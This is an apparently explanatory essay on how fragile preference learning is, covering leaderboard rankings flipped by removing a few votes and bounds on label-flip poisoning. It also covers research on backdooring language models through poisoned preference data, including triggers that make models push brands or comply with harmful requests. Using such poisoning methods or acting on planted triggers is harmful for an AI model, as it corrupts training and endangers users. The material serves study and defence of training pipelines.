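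How ties are counted seems to matter as much as these votes. Chatbot Arena counts a tie as one win and one loss, and counts each vote that isn't a tie twice. The first version of the paper left out ties. In that version, GPT-4-0125-preview ranked first, and removing nine of 39,716 votes put GPT-4-1106-preview ahead.

### A fragile ranking or a fragile reward?

Which item ranks first is a discontinuous function of the rewards, because a tiny change in them can swap the top two items when their rewards are nearly equal. Identifying the top item therefore fails Hadamard's third condition, stability, wherever two items tie for first, even if inferring the rewards meets all three conditions.

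Another experiment shows how close Chatbot Arena was to such a tie. Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the votes, about 575, and repeated this 100 times. The leader stayed first in 77 trials. Removing a random 1% typically shifts an estimated gap by about a tenth of its standard error, so a 23% chance of losing first place implies a lead of only about 0.07 standard errors. When they removed a random 0.1%, the leader stayed first in 97% of trials, which implies a lead of about 0.06 standard errors. For two models with 1,800 comparisons each, a lead of this size would be about 0.005 in reward, or a predicted win rate of 50.1%.

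The two votes reversed a ranking that the data had never clearly established, and they hardly changed the inferred rewards. Someone who chose the lower-ranked model would lose almost nothing by the leaderboard's measure. The result is a good reason to distrust first place on a leaderboard, but it doesn't by itself show that the inferred rewards are unstable.

The other eight datasets were further from a tie. When the researchers removed a random 1% of the comparisons, the leader stayed first in every trial on all eight. But in five of them, removing less than 1% of the comparisons was enough to change the leader when those comparisons were carefully chosen.

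### Why confidence intervals don't settle the matter

Chatbot Arena also publishes a ranking that allows for sampling noise. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own, so several models can share first place. Huang and colleagues applied their method to this ranking too. Removing 29 votes changed the group in first place on Chatbot Arena, and it took 25 on Search Arena, 125 on Vision Arena and 160 on WebDev Arena. Using intervals makes the ranking more conservative, but a small shift in the intervals can still change whether two of them overlap, and therefore which models share first place.

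Confidence intervals measure sampling noise, while worst-case removal measures how few comparisons have to be dropped to change the result. Suppose people prefer A to B 51% of the time. With 10,000 comparisons, A wins about 5,100, and its lead is twice the standard error. With a million comparisons, the lead is 20 times the standard error, so sampling noise is no longer a concern. But in both cases, removing 2% of the comparisons, all wins for A, erases the lead. More data shrinks the standard error but doesn't change the share that has to be removed, which depends only on how strong the preference is.

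This is how *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* could reverse some results in prominent economics studies by removing less than 1% of the data, even though the standard errors were small. In slides for a 2026 conference, Huang and colleagues repeat a rule of thumb from that work that a finding is questionable if removing less than 1% of the data changes it. For a single pair of items, the result fails this test if the preferred item wins less than 50.5% of the time, even with a billion comparisons. The rule therefore detects weak preferences as well as unreliable estimates.

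The right measure depends on what might be wrong with the data. A confidence interval is appropriate if the votes are independent draws from the population of interest. On a public leaderboard they may not be, because one person can vote many times and users choose their own questions. If the people who didn't vote would have voted differently from those who did, the missing votes aren't a random sample, and the worst case limits how much they could change the result.

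### What the check can miss

The last step refits the rewards without the selected votes, so anyone can confirm that a reported change is real. In all nine datasets, removing the votes that the approximation selected did change first place. The method can still fail to find such a set when one exists.

The approximation adds up the effects of removing single votes, but removing several together can have a larger effect than that sum. Suppose a model has won eight of ten comparisons with a well-measured opponent, so its estimated reward is ln 4 ≈ 1.4 above the opponent's. The linear formula predicts that removing either loss would raise the model's reward by 0.5 and removing both would raise it by 1, which would leave it behind a rival that leads it by 1.5. In fact, removing both losses leaves the model with only wins, which makes its estimated reward infinite. Statisticians call this kind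 of failure masking. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023), which uses the same approximation on genetic data, notes that it works best for small sets.

Huang and colleagues mention that one remedy is to remove the most influential vote, recompute all the scores and repeat. They didn't use it because they only needed to show that small decisive sets exist. Their counts are therefore upper limits, and smaller sets might also decide the result.

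### Adding votes and randomising them

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulated an attacker adding votes to past Chatbot Arena data. It took 696 added votes to lift the second-placed model to first, and 557 to push the first-placed model down to second. These are about 4% of the votes each model already had, far more than the two removals above. But the leaders were different models, with a different margin, and an attacker can't choose which models to compare. Because the site picks the pairs, the simulated attacker needed 45,000 and 35,000 attempts, respectively, to cast those votes. Chatbot Arena told the researchers that it knew of no real attempts at manipulation, and it has since added defences.

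An attacker can also raise a model's rank by voting on pairs that don't include it. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated attacks on a larger dataset of 1.7 million votes. With 5,000 new votes, they raised a model five places, from 92nd to 87th, by voting strategically on every pair, but at most one place when they exploited only pairs that included it. With 20,000 votes, they could raise it five or six places even if none of the new pairs included it.

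By contrast, every decisive set that Huang and colleagues examined on Chatbot Arena involved at least one of the models that swapped places. The resistor picture explains the difference. Votes on a pair of models have the most leverage over the gap between them, so someone who can remove any vote will pick one that involves those models. An attacker who can't choose the pairs can use only weaker, indirect effects.

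Careless votes can also change models' rankings. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) replaced 10% of the labels in a Chatbot Arena dataset with random ones and tracked the rankings of three models. One rose from 39th to 34th, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed 21st. When they replaced only 5%, the model that had risen fell two places, so chance probably accounts for much of the movement. All three models ranked well below the top and together appeared in less than 10% of the comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show that careless votes would change which model ranks first.

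### Trained reward models

Little published work applies a worst-case removal test to a trained reward model. Jessica Hullman, a Northwestern University computer scientist who wasn't involved in the study, suggests in the MIT News article that seeing how few preferences could change a fine-tuned model's behaviour might lead to more careful data collection.

In the closest experiment, *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF with between 0 and 50% of the labels swapped at random. The average reward margin halved when about 16% of the labels were swapped for a model with 86 million parameters, and about 33% for one with 2 billion. This is reassuring about misclicks, but it doesn't test the effect of a few chosen errors. The leaderboards also changed little when votes were removed at random, even though removing a few chosen votes could change first place.

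*Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) computes influence scores for a reward model, using about 8,500 comparisons of short summaries. The goal is to decide which training examples to discard, not to find the smallest set that would change a conclusion. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests a different kind of stability, namely whether an already trained model reverses its preference when the answers are reworded but keep their meaning.

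Part of the difficulty is the final step of the method, refitting the model. Refitting a leaderboard takes little time and always gives the same answer, but retraining a large network takes a lot of compute, and the result also depends on random choices such as the order of the examples. A changed reward therefore isn't necessarily due to the missing comparisons. The influence scores are also less reliable, because the curvature matrix of a large network has many directions of near-zero curvature.

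A few comparisons could also move the reward itself, not just a ranking, along those flat directions. In the earlier example with 1,000 comparisons, only ten pairs had code in one answer and not the other. Suppose the answer with code won five of the ten. If we remove the five it lost, which are 0.5% of the data, the answer with code wins all five that remain. Without regularization, the best-fitting weight on code is then infinite, and the fitted reward is higher for any answer with code than for any answer without it.

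## How far can deliberate poisoning move the reward?

Removing two votes changed first place on Chatbot Arena but hardly moved the rewards. Someone who wants a chatbot to promote a brand or answer dangerous questions needs to move the rewards much further. They might reverse labels in a preference dataset or add comparisons of their own. Collecting comparisons is expensive, so developers often train on public datasets, and Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Best-of-Venom* that outsiders could tamper with these.

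### What one flipped label does

Suppose the reward is linear, r = w · φ, and a comparison has the feature difference z = φ(winner) − φ(loser). Let p be the model's predicted chance that the recorded winner wins. The gradient of this comparison's loss is −(1 − p)z. If someone flips the label, the gradient becomes pz. The flip has therefore changed it by

pz + (1 − p)z = z.

Because the prediction p cancels, a flip shifts the gradient by the same vector whatever the current weights are. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proves this for DPO with a log-linear language model, in which the log-probability of each answer is a weighted sum of its features plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In that case the shift is τz, where τ is the strength of DPO's penalty. The paper also derives the version above for linear reward models.

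The earlier formula, Δr ≈ H⁻¹Δs, was an approximation for small changes, but this identity is exact for any number of flips. Each flip adds w · z to the loss, which tilts the loss surface without changing its curvature. How far the lowest point moves therefore depends on the surface's original curvature.

With a neural network, the shift is the difference between the gradients for the two answers, and both gradients change as the network trains. Yang and colleagues show that the identity then holds only at one setting of the weights at a time. The results below are therefore theorems about linear models and only a rough guide to large networks.

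### A ceiling on the movement

Suppose we average the loss over N comparisons, and its curvature is at least m in every direction. The gradient of the clean loss is zero at the clean solution. At the poisoned solution, it has to cancel the total shift from the flips, s. Moving the weights by a distance D changes the gradient by at least mD, so

D ≤ ‖s‖/m.

The curvature m is at least cλ. Here c is the slope factor, the smallest value of p(1 − p) among the compared pairs, and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature-difference covariance matrix. If no feature vector is longer than 1, no feature difference is longer than 2, and flipping a fraction f of the labels shifts the average gradient by at most 2f. The bound becomes

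D ≤ 2f/(cλ).

Suppose someone flips 0.5% of the labels and the slope factor is 0.1, the value for a pair where one answer has an 89% chance of winning. If the smallest eigenvalue is 0.01, the weights can move by at most 0.01/0.001 = 10. If it is 0.1, they can move by at most 0.01/0.01 = 1. The reward difference between two answers could then change by as much as 20 in the first case and 2 in the second.

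This is only an upper bound. The weights could move that far only if every flipped pair differed by the full length of 2, all in the direction that the data cover worst. With an eigenvalue of 0.01, this can't happen, because if 0.5% of the pairs differed by 2 in that direction, the average squared difference there would be at least 0.02.

The earlier example with code has the same eigenvalue. Only ten of its 1,000 comparisons affect the weight on code, and the answer with code won five of them. Reversing two of the five losses raises the weight from 0 to ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85, below the ceiling of 4 for two flips. But reversing all five, which is 0.5% of the data, makes the best-fitting weight infinite, just as removing them did. The ceiling of 10 for five flips doesn't apply here because the bound requires the slope factor to stay at 0.1 or above all the way from the clean solution to the poisoned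 one, and these flips push the ten pairs onto the flat part of the curve, where the slope factor approaches zero.

Yang, Xu and Lai (October 2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, proved a bound of this form for a version of DPO that discards some training pairs as a defence. The bound holds after any number of training steps. To keep the slope factor above zero, they assume that the weights stay within a fixed distance of their starting point. They count only directions in which training can move the weights, which excludes those with an eigenvalue of exactly zero, but they acknowledge that the remaining curvature can still be small.

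The ceiling is very different if we measure the change only on the pairs that annotators compared. Let d be the change in the weights, and let R be the typical change in reward difference, meaning the root mean square of d · z over all the comparisons. The average gradient changes by −s between the two solutions. Multiplying this change by d gives a number that is at least cR², because of the curvature. It is also at most √f · R, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, because only the flipped comparisons contribute to s. Therefore

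R ≤ √f/c.

If 0.5% of the labels are flipped and the slope factor is 0.1, the typical change in the reward is at most 0.71, no matter how poorly the data cover some directions. Shah et al. and Zhu et al. found the same pattern for random error.

### How many flips a target requires

An attacker usually has a particular goal, which we can represent as a target setting of the weights. Let g be the gradient of the clean loss at the target, this time summed over all comparisons instead of averaged. It measures how strongly the clean data pull the weights away from the target. The flips have to cancel g, and in DPO each flip contributes a shift of length at most 2τ. Yang and colleagues conclude that reaching the target exactly takes at least

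‖g‖/(2τ)

flips. For a linear reward model, the same argument gives ‖g‖/2. If the attacker can tolerate a leftover gradient of length ε, the requirement falls to (‖g‖ − ε)/(2τ), or (‖g‖ − ε)/2 for the linear reward.

Doubling the amount of clean data of the same kind doubles its pull, so the minimum number of flips is a fixed share of the dataset. That share depends on the direction of the target. Suppose there are 100,000 comparisons, each with a slope factor of about 0.1, and the target is a distance of 1 from the clean solution. If the average squared feature difference in that direction is 0.01, the pull is about 100,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 100, and the bound is only 50 flips, or 0.05% of the data. If the average squared difference is 1, the pull is about 10,000 and the bound is 5,000 flips, or 5%.

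These minimums assume that all the shifts point the same way. If they point in different directions, they add up more slowly. Yang and colleagues use this to prove two certificates, which are conditions under which no set of K flips can reach the target, whatever method the attacker uses. Let V be the matrix whose columns are the shifts from all the possible flips, and let ‖V‖ be the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. No K flips can succeed if

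‖g‖ − ε > √K · ‖V‖.

Suppose 100,000 comparisons of answers under a linear reward have feature differences spread evenly over 100 directions, with an average squared difference of 0.02 in each. Then ‖V‖ is √(100,000 × 0.02) ≈ 45. If the clean data pull with a strength of 5,000 at the target, the simple bound shows that an attacker needs at least 2,500 flips, and the certificate raises that minimum to 12,500.

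The other certificate uses the length of the longest shift, B, and the coherence μ, which is the largest absolute cosine between any two shifts. It rules out K flips if

(‖g‖ − ε)² > B²(K + μK(K − 1)).

When μ is 0, the shifts are all at right angles and the length of their sum grows only as √K. When μ is 1, the condition reduces to the simple bound. In a large dataset, at least two pairs will probably differ in almost the same way, which puts μ close to 1. This certificate is therefore likely to help mainly with small or unusually varied datasets.

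A dataset that fails both certificates may still be safe. Deciding whether any set of flips can reach a given target is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Each certificate also applies to only one target, and the certificates give the least protection for targets in poorly covered directions, because g is small there.

Yang and colleagues tested the theory on Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a dataset of preferences taken from Reddit votes. They defined the target so that seven particular flips among 50 comparisons would reach it, and their algorithms found exactly those seven. After retraining, the total difference in answer probabilities was about 0.012 between the poisoned model and the target, and 0.224 between the poisoned and clean models. The gradient argument therefore works on real features. But because they chose a target they knew was reachable,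 the test doesn't show how many flips an arbitrary target would take.

### Adding comparisons instead of flipping them

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, study an attacker who can't change the existing labels but can add comparisons. They assume that the attacker knows everything about the training process and can find a pair of answers with any desired feature difference. For RLHF with its usual penalty and single answers to prompts, they prove that the smallest sufficient number of added comparisons is at most

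(λ‖w†‖² + 2n‖w†‖)/0.278,

rounded up. In this formula, w† is a set of reward weights that would make the trained model match the target, n is the number of clean comparisons, and λ is now the strength of the penalty on large weights. With 100,000 clean comparisons, λ = 1 and ‖w†‖ = 1, about 718,000 added comparisons are enough, or seven times the clean data. With no clean data at all, four are enough.

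This upper bound grows in proportion to the amount of clean data. It shows that adding that many comparisons is enough for the attack, although Yang and colleagues cite it as evidence that an attacker needs that many. For DPO, Nika and colleagues prove a lower bound, but it includes a subtraction of n, the number of clean comparisons. If λ is 1 and the target's weights are a distance of 10 from the starting model's, the bound is at most 360 − n, so with 360 or more clean comparisons it doesn't show that the attacker needs to add any. They acknowledge that the bound is meaningful only when the clean dataset is small or the target is far from the starting model.

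The gradient argument gives a more useful lower bound. An added comparison with feature vectors no longer than 1 contributes a gradient of length at most 2 to a linear reward model's loss. Cancelling the clean data's gradient g at a fixed target therefore takes at least ‖g‖/2 added comparisons, the same minimum as for flips. So the required number grows in proportion to the amount of clean data, but the proportion can be tiny if the target lies in a direction that the clean data covers poorly.

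Nika and colleagues also compare the two training methods. They find that the further the target is from the starting model, the harder DPO is to poison relative to RLHF. That conclusion depends on the lower bound for DPO, so it has the same limits, and the experiments below suggest the opposite.

### Early measurements

In 2024, several groups poisoned preference data and measured the effect on trained models. Baumgärtner and colleagues tried to make models mention a chosen name, such as Coca Cola or Pfizer, positively or negatively. They poisoned two public datasets with comparisons that favoured such replies. The added comparisons equalled 4.6% of a 44,000-comparison subset of HH-RLHF and 1% of SHP's 349,000 comparisons.

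On HH-RLHF, a reward model trained on clean data preferred the planted kind of reply to the annotators' original choice in 22% of test cases, compared with 88% after poisoning. On SHP, the figure rose from 65% to 90%. Accuracy on ordinary test comparisons stayed the same, at 71.8% on HH-RLHF and about 73% on SHP.

They then trained a language model for three rounds on whichever of its own answers the poisoned reward model scored highest. By their criterion, the attack succeeded for 18 of 24 combinations of dataset, name and sentiment. When the goal was a positive mention, the model ended up giving one in response to at least 95% of test prompts for all six names on HH-RLHF and four of the six on SHP. Negative mentions were harder to produce. The researchers had also put planted replies into the data for the initial fine-tuning, so the poisoned reward model caused only part of the effect.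 When they had a clean reward model rank the same answers, it rarely ranked the planted kind first unless most of the answers were already like that.

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) trained 22 language models with DPO after altering 3% of HH-RLHF. The changes were meant to plant a backdoor, making each model mention a chosen name or topic only when the user's message contained a particular phrase, called the trigger. The trigger raised the rate of mentions, averaged over four names and topics, by less than 1 percentage point in the most resistant model and by 82 points in the most vulnerable. Without the trigger, most models' rates differed from a clean model's by less than 2 points.

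Larger models weren't consistently safer. The average effect fell from 67 points in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to 12 in the 13-billion version, but rose from 31 points in the 7-billion version of Qwen 2.5 to 78 in the 14-billion version. Even within the smaller Llama 2, the same share of poisoned data raised mentions of Tesla by 4 points and mentions of Trump by 96. The share of poisoned data alone therefore predicts the damage poorly, although Fu and colleagues found a log-linear relationship between the two when they varied the share.

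### Flips aimed at one kind of judgement

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of poisoning on the reward model directly. They trained models on about 102,000 comparisons from two safety datasets, flipping some labels either at random or to damage judgements about safety. They then tested the models on RewardBench, a public set of comparisons with known answers. The table gives the percentage of safety and general chat comparisons that the 1-billion-parameter model ordered correctly.

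| Labels flipped | Safety, random flips | Chat, random flips | Safety, targeted flips | Chat, targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| 0.5% | 93.2 | 91.9 | 83.1 | 89.1 |
| 1% | 91.9 | 89.9 | 79.7 | 89.1 |
| 2.5% | 92.0 | 88.3 | 78.1 | 87.7 |
| 5% | 92.8 | 84.1 | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Flipping about 500 chosen labels more than doubled the model's errors on safety, from 7.7% to 16.9%, without clearly affecting its judgements about chat. Flipping ten times as many labels at random had no visible effect on safety. A 3-billion-parameter model's safety score fell from 94.9% to 86.9% with targeted flips of 0.5% of the labels, and to 75.1% with 5%. Some scores rose after random flips, so differences of a point or two probably reflect chance.

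### Poisoning more than one stage

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, asked what happens when attackers corrupt both the initial fine-tuning data and the preference data. The goal was again a backdoor, this time one that made the model comply with harmful requests containing a trigger phrase. The fine-tuning data included 4,500 examples of refusals, and the preference data came from HH-RLHF. The researchers counted how often the final model gave harmful answers when the phrase was present. These are the results for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DPO:

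| Refusals corrupted | Preference comparisons corrupted | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |

Before DPO, corrupting 2% of the refusals gave a success rate above 90%, but training on clean comparisons brought it close to zero. Sanderson and colleagues argue that the clean comparisons deactivated the backdoor without removing it, since adding a small amount of poisoned preference data brought it back. This fits the linear picture, in which clean comparisons can raise the reward for refusing in general until it outweighs the trigger's effect, while the trigger's own weight stays almost unchanged. A little poisoned data may then be enough for the trigger to outweigh the reward for refusing again.

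In the last row, 0.5% is only about 22 examples. The percentages in the two columns refer to different datasets, so their sum isn't meaningful.

Models trained with a separate reward model were harder to corrupt. Poisoning either 5% of the reward model's comparisons or 2% of the refusals had almost no effect by itself. Doing both produced a working backdoor in the larger models, but not in the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

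Poisoning a larger share of the comparisons doesn't guarantee that the attack succeeds, even with DPO. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), poisoning 10% of the comparisons made the attack succeed on 30% of new prompts for a Pythia model and 7% for a Qwen model. Both models had learned to favour the planted answer in about 99% of the poisoned training comparisons, but this preference carried over only partly to what they wrote.

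### Why a small share can be enough

Most of the successful attacks corrupted between 0.5% and 5% of the comparisons. The number of planted comparisons needed can still grow in proportion to the clean data, because the proportion depends on the target. Clean comparisons rarely involve a particular brand or trigger phrase, so the loss curves little in that direction and planted comparisons can easily move the reward. If the clean data contain no information about a behaviour, the situation resembles the one in which Nika and colleagues found that four comparisons were enough. Real triggers appear in otherwise ordinary prompts, so clean comparisons on similar prompts probably still limit how far the reward moves.

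A behaviour that is rare in the training data can become common in use. The positive mentions of the brand that Baumgärtner and colleagues added to the data ended up in nearly every answer, including answers to prompts unrelated to the brand. The attack was narrow only in that it changed a feature on which the clean comparisons hardly differed. Ordinary test comparisons hardly differ on that feature either, which explains why the poisoned reward models did as well on them as clean ones.

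Reversing the whole reward takes far more corrupted data. If people choose the better answer 75% of the time, an attacker has to flip more than a quarter of a pair's labels to reverse the recorded majority, so reversing every pair means flipping more than a quarter of the labels in the dataset. Random corruption is weak for similar reasons, as the random label swaps in *Aligning to Illusions* illustrate.

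This explanation comes from the linear theory and has not been tested directly, because none of these experiments measured the curvature in the direction under attack. The results of Shi and colleagues support it only in part. Their training data were about safety and covered general chat poorly. As the theory would suggest, flipping 5% of the labels at random hurt chat more than safety, and a less precisely targeted attack with the same number of flips reduced accuracy on chat to 57.5%, not far above guessing. But the most precise attack did its damage on safety, which the data covered best. This may be because many safety judgements are nearly unanimous and so add little curvature.

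## What happens when different people make the comparisons?

The inferred reward can change with the mix of annotators, even if nobody makes a mistake or tampers with the data. Suppose people in group A prefer answer X to answer Y 90% of the time, and people in group B only 20% of the time. If a developer hires equal numbers from both groups, the pooled preference for X is 55%, and X's fitted reward is 0.20 higher than Y's. If the developer replaces one annotator in ten, so that only 40% come from group A, the pooled preference for X falls to 48%, and Y's reward is 0.08 higher than X's.

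The reward gap moved by only 0.28, so this isn't a failure of Hadamard's third condition. Replacing a fraction f of the annotators, like flipping a fraction f of the labels, changes the pooled preference on a pair by at most f. But random flips pull all the gaps towards zero, while a change of annotators alters the labels wherever the two groups' values differ. If the new annotators care less about warmth, for example, their labels consistently lower the weight on warmth. Collecting more data doesn't help, because even a million comparisons from the second pool would still give about 48%.

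### Swapping real annotators

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, measured how often two pools of annotators disagree. In the main dataset, MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two screened experts labelled each of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models. Jha kept the 2,885 comparisons on which the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts agreed with each other. The two pools chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these, and in another 14.4% one pool chose a winner while the other called a tie. On MT-bench, the benchmark's creators and recruited experts chose opposite winners in 8.5% of 246 comparisons that both groups had judged.

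Some of this is probably ordinary noise. Across all of MultiPref, the two experts disagreed with each other on half the comparisons. With only two experts per comparison, the data can't show how often a second pair of experts would have reversed the first.

Despite these reversals, both pools ranked the six models in the same order. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Each model took part in about 3,500 comparisons, so random disagreement alone would typically move its win rate by only about 1 point. The pools therefore probably differ slightly in taste. For evenly matched models, a 1.9-point change in win rate corresponds to a difference of about 0.08 in reward.

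The ranking survived mainly because most of the models were further apart than that. The two closest, 0.8 points apart, had a 38% chance of trading places. Jha estimates that the same change of annotators would have a 28% chance of displacing at least one model on a six-model leaderboard. With ten models spread over the same range, the chance is 86%, and with twenty it is above 99.9%.

Jha suspects that changing who makes the comparisons affects reward models more than leaderboards, because reward models learn from individual labels, but didn't train any reward models. The effect on reward models is probably somewhere between the effect on individual labels and the effect on leaderboards. A reward model's shared weights average over many labels, which largely cancels random reversals but not consistent differences in taste.

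For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. They fine-tuned seven models with DPO on ratings from different groups, with equal numbers from each, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini score the models' answers. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered the toxicity score by 0.035. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised the emotional awareness score by 0.049, and training on white instead of Black participants' ratings raised it by 0.046.

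Fine-tuning on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered the toxicity score by 0.242, about seven times the difference between men's and women's ratings. Fine-tuning on everyone's ratings of emotional awareness raised that score by only 0.083, and the difference between liberals and conservatives was more than half that. These experiments replaced one group entirely with another, so replacing a tenth of the raters would presumably have a much smaller effect.

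How the researchers combined conflicting ratings affected toxicity more than the raters' gender did. At least two people rated each answer, and they disagreed about 85% of the time. Keeping every rating lowered toxicity by 0.242, averaging the ratings by 0.229 and taking the majority vote by 0.158. Using only unanimous ratings lowered it by 0.039, but also discarded most of the data. Averaging and majority voting both leave one rating per answer, so the amount of data probably doesn't explain the difference between them. An average keeps some information about how strongly people disagreed, which a majority vote discards.

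### What a pooled reward represents

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when people have different rewards, a single reward fitted to their comparisons ranks items by Borda count, provided that annotators compare all pairs equally often. Borda count is a well-known voting rule that scores each item by the probability that people choose it over another item, averaged over all the other items.

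This happens because, under the balance condition from earlier, each item's predicted wins equal its actual wins at the best fit. When every item is compared with every other equally often, an item with a higher reward always has more predicted wins, so ranking the items by reward gives the same order as ranking them by actual wins.

The Borda count and the average reward can favour different answers. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example with two answers. For 90% of users, the first has a reward of 0.5 and the second has a reward of 1. The other 10% find the second answer offensive, so for them the rewards are 0.5 and −10. The average reward is 0.5 for the first answer and −0.1 for the second. But people choose the second answer 56% of the time, so its pooled reward is higher. Offended users would reject the second answer almost every time whether its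 reward were −10 or −5, so the difference barely affects the pooled reward.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe how this could harm a minority. In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise high-school students on college admissions, using feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These customers prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This helps most users slightly but does much greater harm to the students who need the grant.

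The pooled ranking of two answers can also depend on a third. In another example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, half of the users are of type A and half are of type B, with these rewards:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Type B | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 2 |

If annotators compare only answers 1 and 2, answer 2 wins 50.2% of the time and gets the higher reward. Adding answer 3, which is nobody's favourite, puts answer 1 first, because answer 1 beats answer 3 in 86% of comparisons and answer 2 beats answer 3 in only 63%. This happens even though nobody has changed their mind about answers 1 and 2. Each type of annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model, but their pooled choices don't, so the fitted rewards depend on the mix of pairs compared, as they did with the cycle of A, B and C.

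Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example, type B users could put answer 2 back in first place by always claiming to prefer answer 3 to answer 1. Answer 1 would then win only 49% of its comparisons with answer 3. These users wouldn't need access to anyone else's labels, so a developer would find misreporting harder to rule out than tampering.

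As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues estimate a distribution of possible rewards for each response instead of a single number. A wide distribution suggests that people disagree or that they applied different criteria. On HH-RLHF, in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, the method detected the conflict between the two criteria. Penalising responses with wide distributions also made the preference model much less likely to favour answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.

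### Estimating reliability along with the rewards

Some disagreement comes from carelessness, and a developer would like to give careless annotators less weight. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate a reward rᵢ for each item and a reliability βₛ for each worker s at the same time. They assume that worker s prefers item i to item j with probability

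σ(βₛ(rᵢ − rⱼ)).

A worker with a reliability of 1 follows the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. A reliability between 0 and 1 shrinks all the gaps by the same factor, like the higher temperature described earlier. A worker with a reliability of 0 guesses, and one with a reliability of −1 picks the worse item as often as a fully reliable worker picks the better one.

The rewards and reliabilities multiply each other, so the likelihood no longer has the simple single-peaked shape that it has in the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Shejole and colleagues therefore repeat three steps:

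1. Give each comparison a weight κ = tanh(η/2)/(2η), where η is the worker's current reliability times the current reward gap. The weight is ¼ when η is zero and smaller when the model predicts a lopsided result. With these weights fixed, a quadratic function can stand in for the log-likelihood.
2. Hold the rewards fixed and set each worker's reliability to Σd / (2Σκd²), where d is the reward of the item they chose minus the reward of the item they rejected.
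3. Hold the reliabilities fixed and solve a set of linear equations for the rewards, in which each comparison has the weight β²κ.

Suppose a worker makes ten comparisons between items whose rewards differ by 1, and chooses the better item six times. Then Σd is 6 − 4 = 2, κ is about ¼, and the worker's reliability is 2/(2 × 2.5) = 0.4. A worker who chooses the worse item six times gets −0.4, so each of their votes counts in favour of the item they rejected. In the circuit used earlier, halving a worker's reliability quadruples the resistance of their comparisons, because the equations for the rewards contain β².

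The gains were modest with real workers. On 250,249 judgements about which of two faces was older, the method ordered 79.2% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.0% for the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed test questions, which probably left little room for improvement. On 11,763 comparisons of how hard passages were to read, the method reached 69.6%, Bradley-Terry 68.0%, and CrowdBT, an older reliability method, 70.0%.

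The advantage was much larger when the researchers added simulated spammers to the face data, until they made up 44% of the workers. Some spammers chose at random, some always chose the same side of the screen, and others deliberately chose the wrong answer. The ordinary model's ranking became substantially worse, but the best reliability models ranked the faces nearly as well as before.

In a simulation where workers' reliabilities were spread evenly from −1 to 1, the ordinary model did badly no matter how many comparisons it had, because the reliable and reversed workers cancel out and the pooled preference on every pair is 50%. But when no workers were reversed and comparisons were scarce, the ordinary model did better than the new method because it has fewer quantities to estimate. The new method's theoretical guarantee covers only rewards between −0.1 and 0.1, a range in which even the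 best item beats the worst only 55% of the time.

*RE-PO* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models. It trains them on MultiPref with a modified form of DPO and, during training, estimates how reliable each of 227 annotators is. It rated most annotators as highly reliable and gave a smaller group less weight. Two language models trained this way scored higher on AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of chatbot answers, than the same models trained with ordinary DPO.

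### Two mirror-image solutions

In Shejole and colleagues' model, the probability depends only on the product of the reliability and the reward gap, so the unit of reward is again a convention. They set the unit by rescaling the rewards to have an average square of 1.

Reversing the sign of every reward and every reliability doesn't change the product. This ambiguity is more serious, because a second solution fits equally well but reverses the ranking. Collecting more comparisons doesn't tell us which solution is right. We need to assume that workers are reliable on balance, or to know the right answer to a few questions. Shejole and colleagues in effect make the first assumption by starting every worker at a reliability of 0.8. They report identical performance whether they start at a given reliability or at its negative. The fit should be identical, but the ranking should be reversed unless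 another step corrects the sign.

When reliable and reversed workers balance, the assumption does not determine which of the two mirror-image solutions is correct. Near that point, replacing a few workers can switch the solution and reverse every reward.

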